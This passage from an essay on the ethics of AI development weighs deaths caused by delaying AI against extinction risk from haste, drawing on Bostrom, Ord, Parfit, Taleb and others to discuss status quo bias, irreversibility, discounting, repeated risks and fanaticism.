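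Accidents also attract more attention than delays do. Within two months, the attack on Hugging Face had helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. When a delay keeps researchers from discovering a cure that year, there is no comparable event for people to notice.

The losses can also grow at different speeds. Deaths from delay add up at a fairly steady rate, so a mistake noticed after two years causes about twice as many deaths as one noticed after a year. Damage from AI can multiply, because agents share what they learn and people can copy a model. If the damage doubled every month, it would be about 4,000 times as large after a year. Few harms would keep doubling for that long, but even a few doublings could make a late correction useless. This difference favours caution when the danger can spread by itself, but it matters much less for a harm such as bad medical advice from a chatbot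 that its owner can switch off.

### Who gains from a correction?

A society can correct an error of caution by resuming development. Later patients then get their cures, and medicine may nearly catch up after some years, but this doesn't help people who died in the meantime. On Bostrom's assumptions, a worldwide delay that governments ended after two years would already have caused about 112 million deaths.

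The same is true of errors of haste that humanity survives. After thalidomide, governments changed their drug laws, and the new laws protected later babies but could not repair the limbs of those already harmed. When people call a mistake correctable, they usually mean that society can recover, even if the victims cannot. Someone who counts only the victims has no reason to think that a delay that causes a million deaths is more correctable than an accident that causes a million deaths.

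Victims of haste can sometimes identify who harmed them and seek compensation. Many thalidomide survivors eventually received payments. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents and wants a court to make the company change how it tests models. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglects safety. By contrast, a patient who dies because nobody invented a cure has nobody to sue and no way to prove the loss. Courts can therefore correct errors of haste in a way they can't correct errors of caution, which may push companies and regulators towards too much caution.

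### Is it only a preference for things as they are?

Since the conditions give a mixed result, the strong feeling that haste is worse may come from people's tendency to prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

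The philosophers Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They propose a test for it. If someone thinks that either increasing or decreasing some quantity would be bad, that person has to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Most quantities could take many values, and only a few of those could be better than the values near them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people object to the idea, but hardly any of them would want to make everyone slightly less intelligent.

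Someone who opposes building AI more capable than today's may also want to get rid of today's models, in which case they aren't attached to the present level. If they want to keep today's models, they have to explain why progress should stop at about the level of 2026. "AI spreads misinformation" would be a poor explanation, because it seems to be an objection to today's models too.

The test can also challenge people who oppose a slowdown. AI is advancing quickly, so someone who prefers the status quo may be attached to the present pace. Suppose an earthquake destroyed enough chip factories to halve that pace, and governments paid for new factories to restore it. Once the old factories reopened, progress would be faster than it is now. Someone who supported the new factories but would then close some factories seems to think today's pace is exactly right, and needs to explain why. Someone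 who would keep them all open has accepted that faster progress would be good. A supporter of slower development would not have replaced the lost factories.

Bostrom and Ord accept that people can have good reasons to leave things as they are, including risk. If a change would probably bring a small gain but might bring an enormous loss, it can be prudent to refuse it, even if nobody thinks the present situation is ideal. They add that uncertainty alone is not enough, because results may also turn out much better than predicted. In their view, the expected losses have to be greater than the expected gains.

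For example, suppose that building more capable AI has a 99 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of ruin, while giving up today's AI would certainly bring a loss of 50. If ruin counts as −100,000, the expected value of building is 99 − 1,000 = −901. Both changes are then bad, so even an unbiased person would keep AI at its present level. If ruin counts as only −1,000, the expected value is 99 − 10 = 89, and a refusal to build needs some other explanation. Building has a positive expected value only when ruin is less than 99 times as bad as the gain is good.

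Someone who refuses to accept a small chance of ruin can therefore pass the reversal test. They might keep today's models but stop there, if today's models can't cause extinction and much stronger ones might. The calculation has to include both the dangers AI would create and those it would reduce, such as pandemics. Bostrom and Ord warn that their test gives less definite answers about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a good stopping point. Superintelligence would be a very large change, so the test is better at exposing bias about whether to build the next model than about whether to build superintelligence.

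## What makes extinction different from other permanent losses?

Someone who refuses a small chance of ruin can pass the reversal test only if ruin is many times worse than an ordinary loss. People who think extinction is that much worse usually give one of three reasons: it destroys an enormous future, it leaves nobody to make later choices, or it becomes nearly certain if people keep taking a small risk of it.

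### The size of the lost future

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Survivors who rebuilt could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

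Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness of future people. Others care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements of these kinds would probably have come in later centuries.

Estimates of how bad extinction would be vary enormously. Matthew Rendall cites one estimate that killing everyone would be roughly a million times worse than killing 99 per cent of people. He also cites Posner, who put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 and called this figure very conservative. By Posner's estimate, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $6 trillion, about seven weeks of world output at the time.

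Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, reaches a far larger number, though he begins with what looks like an argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at a time. Each century of delay in settling it would therefore mean losing about 10²³ possible lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

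But galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could realistically delay space settlement by more than a few decades. In a simple version of Bostrom's reasoning, a good future lasts T years, each year is equally valuable, and humanity reaches that future with probability p. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T years on average, while a delay of D years loses p × D. The delay is worthwhile if

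D < 0.01 × T / p.

If T is a billion years, D can be 10 million years even when p is 1, and longer when p is smaller. So Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

On the same assumptions, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. When only the deaths of people alive today counted, the threshold was 0.7 percentage points, about seven million times as high.

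### Whose lives count?

A person-affecting view removes most of the argument from size. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99 per cent war kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills 80 million more. If only those 8 billion people count, most people are right that the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars.

Bostrom accepted this in 2003. He wrote that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster roughly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. He added that people should put their chance of living long enough to benefit from space settlement at 1 per cent or more. That is a reason for speed as well as safety, and his 2026 paper tries to balance the two.

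Parfit raises a problem for person-affecting views. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy that causes a deadly accident centuries later. Under a safer policy, the victims would never have existed, so the risky policy is not worse for any of them. Yet it still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that the objection to such policies can't depend on harm to particular people, but he admitted he had not found the theory that would explain the objection.

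Giving future lives only a little weight compared with present ones, as some people would, barely weakens the argument. If 8 billion people were alive at any time and each lived for 80 years, a billion years would contain about 10¹⁷ lives. Even if each counted for only a millionth of a present life, together they would outweigh everyone alive today more than tenfold.

Discounting by date has a much stronger effect. If each year counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about four months instead of 10 million years. Many philosophers reject discounting human lives this way, because it makes one death today worse than a million deaths 500 years from now.

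### The end of every later choice

A country stuck in a pause could still leave it, but nobody could reverse an extinction. This reason for treating extinction differently assumes only that later generations would make good use of some of their choices, so it doesn't require an estimate of the number of future lives.

During the Cold War, people argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead". McMahan (1986) thought the comparison too narrow, partly because it ignored the effects of nuclear war on future generations. Those generations might have escaped communist rule, as most of Eastern Europe did in 1989, but nobody could have reversed a nuclear extinction.

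People who survive a catastrophe may still lose their choices. A war that killed 99 per cent of people would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone if the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki call this irreversible civilisational collapse, and note that recovery need not restore today's institutions or technologies. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom worries that survivors might lack the easily extracted coal, oil and minerals that earlier societies used.

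Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes outcomes that people survive. One of his examples is a world government that stops technological progress and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Another is a repressive global regime that allows people only a small part of what a good future could contain. A government set up to enforce a ban on AI could become either. Haste could also lead to tyranny. Bostrom imagines a small group taking over the world through its control of the first superintelligence.

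He thought permanent stagnation or collapse much less likely than sudden extinction, but said people should look at such scenarios more closely if progress slowed substantially. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* puts more weight on the danger of global government. Bostrom later suggested that the world may need a powerful one in case somebody invents a technology that would devastate civilisation by default, but the paper argues that such a government would probably increase existential risk overall.

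Extinction is certain to last, whereas we can only predict that a tyranny or a ban will. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it lasts 100 years on average, and its chance of surviving for 1,000 years is about 0.004 per cent. A century of tyranny would be terrible for the people living under it, but it would last only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future. A regime would have to be almost impossible to overthrow for an extremely long time to do as much damage as extinction. No government has come close to being that secure, though a regime that could monitor everyone's computers would have better tools for staying in power than any earlier one.

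The loss of later choices therefore counts against haste more often than against a pause. But if a ban lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point and had a 2 per cent chance of producing a permanent tyranny, it would make an existential catastrophe more likely.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition should also recognise genocide, because its perpetrators try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. This is a good reason not to treat every survivable atrocity as minor. But after a genocide, other people can still stop the killers and protect the survivors.

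### Small risks taken repeatedly

A 1 per cent chance of extinction may seem tolerable if people take it only once. If they take it every year for a century, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 per cent.

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues treat ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that nobody can leave. A gambler who has lost everything, for example, can't return to the game. Someone who accepts a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one, and will eventually be ruined. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

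Their rule covers only harms that could spread through a whole system. For example, they would allow small amounts of nuclear power but want severe limits on genetically modified crops. They say Sunstein's criticism of precaution overlooks the difference between local harm and global ruin. They also reject the argument that modified crops could prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They would presumably also reject curing diseases as a reason to develop AI.

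Taleb and colleagues add that ruin lasts for ever, so its harm is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit. But permanence by itself doesn't make a harm infinite, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. To explain why total destruction is different, they appeal to the value of "a future that ceases to exist", which is the argument from size again. That future is finite if the Earth has only a billion or so habitable years left.

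Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help people choose between two paths that could both lead to it, because a 1 per cent chance of an infinite loss is as bad as a 10 per cent chance. They have to compare the probabilities instead, and each year of waiting has its own risk, though some natural risks are tiny. According to Bostrom's 2002 paper, an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and an object would probably have to be larger than that to kill everyone. Ten years of waiting therefore adds less than 0.002 per cent to the risk of extinction from an impact.

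Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could be much more dangerous. Suppose they carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would end that risk. If people never build one, the total risk passes 10 per cent after about 105 years and reaches 63 per cent after 1,000. Launching a superintelligence with a one-time 10 per cent risk of extinction would then be safer in the long run than never launching one. But a ten-year pause adds only about 1 per cent, so it is worthwhile if it lets researchers reduce the launch risk from 10 per cent to below about 9 per cent. The build-up of yearly risk is therefore a much better argument against a permanent ban than against a pause.

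It is unclear whether building AI is a repeated gamble. The risks add up if every new model brings a fresh risk of extinction, but if nearly all the danger comes from the first superintelligence, people take the main risk once. Even repeated risks don't always make extinction certain. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total chance of extinction never rises much above 18 per cent.

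Taleb and colleagues warn that measures to prevent ruin can create new systemic risks, so they would rather stop a dangerous activity than add controls. A company that stops training models follows this advice more closely than a world authority that inspects every data centre.

Repeated risk also weakens the argument from size. An online *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* describes a model in which humanity faces a risk of extinction every century. Removing this century's risk adds one century to humanity's average survival time, both when the risk is otherwise always 20 per cent (from four centuries to five) and when it is always 1 per cent (from 99 to 100).

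Removing this century's extinction risk gains much more if the risk falls later. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, removing this century's risk adds 200 centuries to humanity's expected future. People who use the size of the future to argue for caution therefore need to believe that later centuries will be much safer. If they think a well-designed superintelligence would make those centuries safer, they have a strong reason to build it carefully, but not to ban it for ever.

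### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

If 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 100,000 lives on average. A government that maximised expected value would choose that reduction over a programme certain to save 50,000 people, even if the one-in-a-trillion figure was little more than a guess. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that a chance of a large enough benefit is better than a certain smaller one, however small the chance.

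One reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. Irving puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and someone might think a year's pause would lower it by one percentage point, which is far more than one in a trillion. This reply is a good defence of a major policy, but not of every minor precaution that somebody can link to extinction.

Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. But a government that ignored 10,000 risks just under that limit would face a total risk of about 63 per cent. It would have to add up the risks before deciding which to ignore. Sunstein's catastrophe principle was meant to correct the mistake of rounding down too readily.

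People can also limit how much value extra lives add. Parfit considers a limit on the value of happy lives within any one period, such as a century. This would greatly reduce the value of Bostrom's crowded galaxies, but not of a billion-year future, because the limit applies separately to each century. Parfit found that this view has an absurd result if there is no similar limit on the badness of suffering. Imagine an enormous population in which nearly everyone is very happy but one person in ten billion has a life of suffering. Its existence would be very bad if everyone lived in the same century, but very good if the same people were spread over many centuries.

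Some philosophers accept fanaticism because rejecting it also has strange results. Suppose you would always accept a slightly smaller chance of winning in return for a prize a thousand times better. After enough of these trades, you would have a tiny chance of winning an enormous prize. To avoid this, you must at some point refuse a prize a thousand times better because your chance of winning it is slightly lower.

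Fanaticism doesn't consistently favour caution either. A one-in-a-trillion chance that a pause leads to permanent stagnation could matter almost as much as an equal chance that a training run kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, fanaticism can even favour haste, if faster progress gives people alive today a tiny chance of living for billions of years.

### Permanence and size

The three reasons depend on different moral views:

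| Moral view | Lost future | End of later choices | Repeated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All future lives count equally | Outweighs almost any temporary delay, if later risks fall | Matters greatly | Matter for as long as humanity could survive |
| Science, art and justice matter most | Also very large, if the best achievements are still to come | Matters greatly | Matter for as long as progress could continue |
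| Only people who exist or will exist anyway count | Mostly disappears | Matters for choices that affect those people | Matter mainly over their lifetimes |
| Each later year counts for 3 per cent less | Worth about 33 present years | Matters mainly for the near future | Matter mainly over the next few decades |

Comparing permanent extinction with a temporary one separates the effect of permanence from that of the death toll. In a hypothetical temporary extinction, a war kills everyone, but machines raise new people from frozen embryos 1,000 years later and civilisation recovers. If all future lives count equally, humanity loses about a millionth of a billion-year future, and permanent extinction would be about a million times worse. On a person-affecting view, the two would be almost equally bad, because everyone alive at the time of the war dies in both cases.

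Irreversibility therefore matters greatly to people who value the long future, because it means losing all of that future rather than 1,000 years of it. For people who count only those alive now, extinction is bad almost entirely because of the number of deaths, which they can compare directly with the deaths caused by delay.

Permanence matters much less if little future remains. Suppose an asteroid is certain to destroy all life next week, and an AI system kills everyone today. The AI catastrophe is irreversible and ends every later choice, but it deprives people of only a week. Even the argument that extinction is bad because it ends later choices depends on how much time people would have had to make them.
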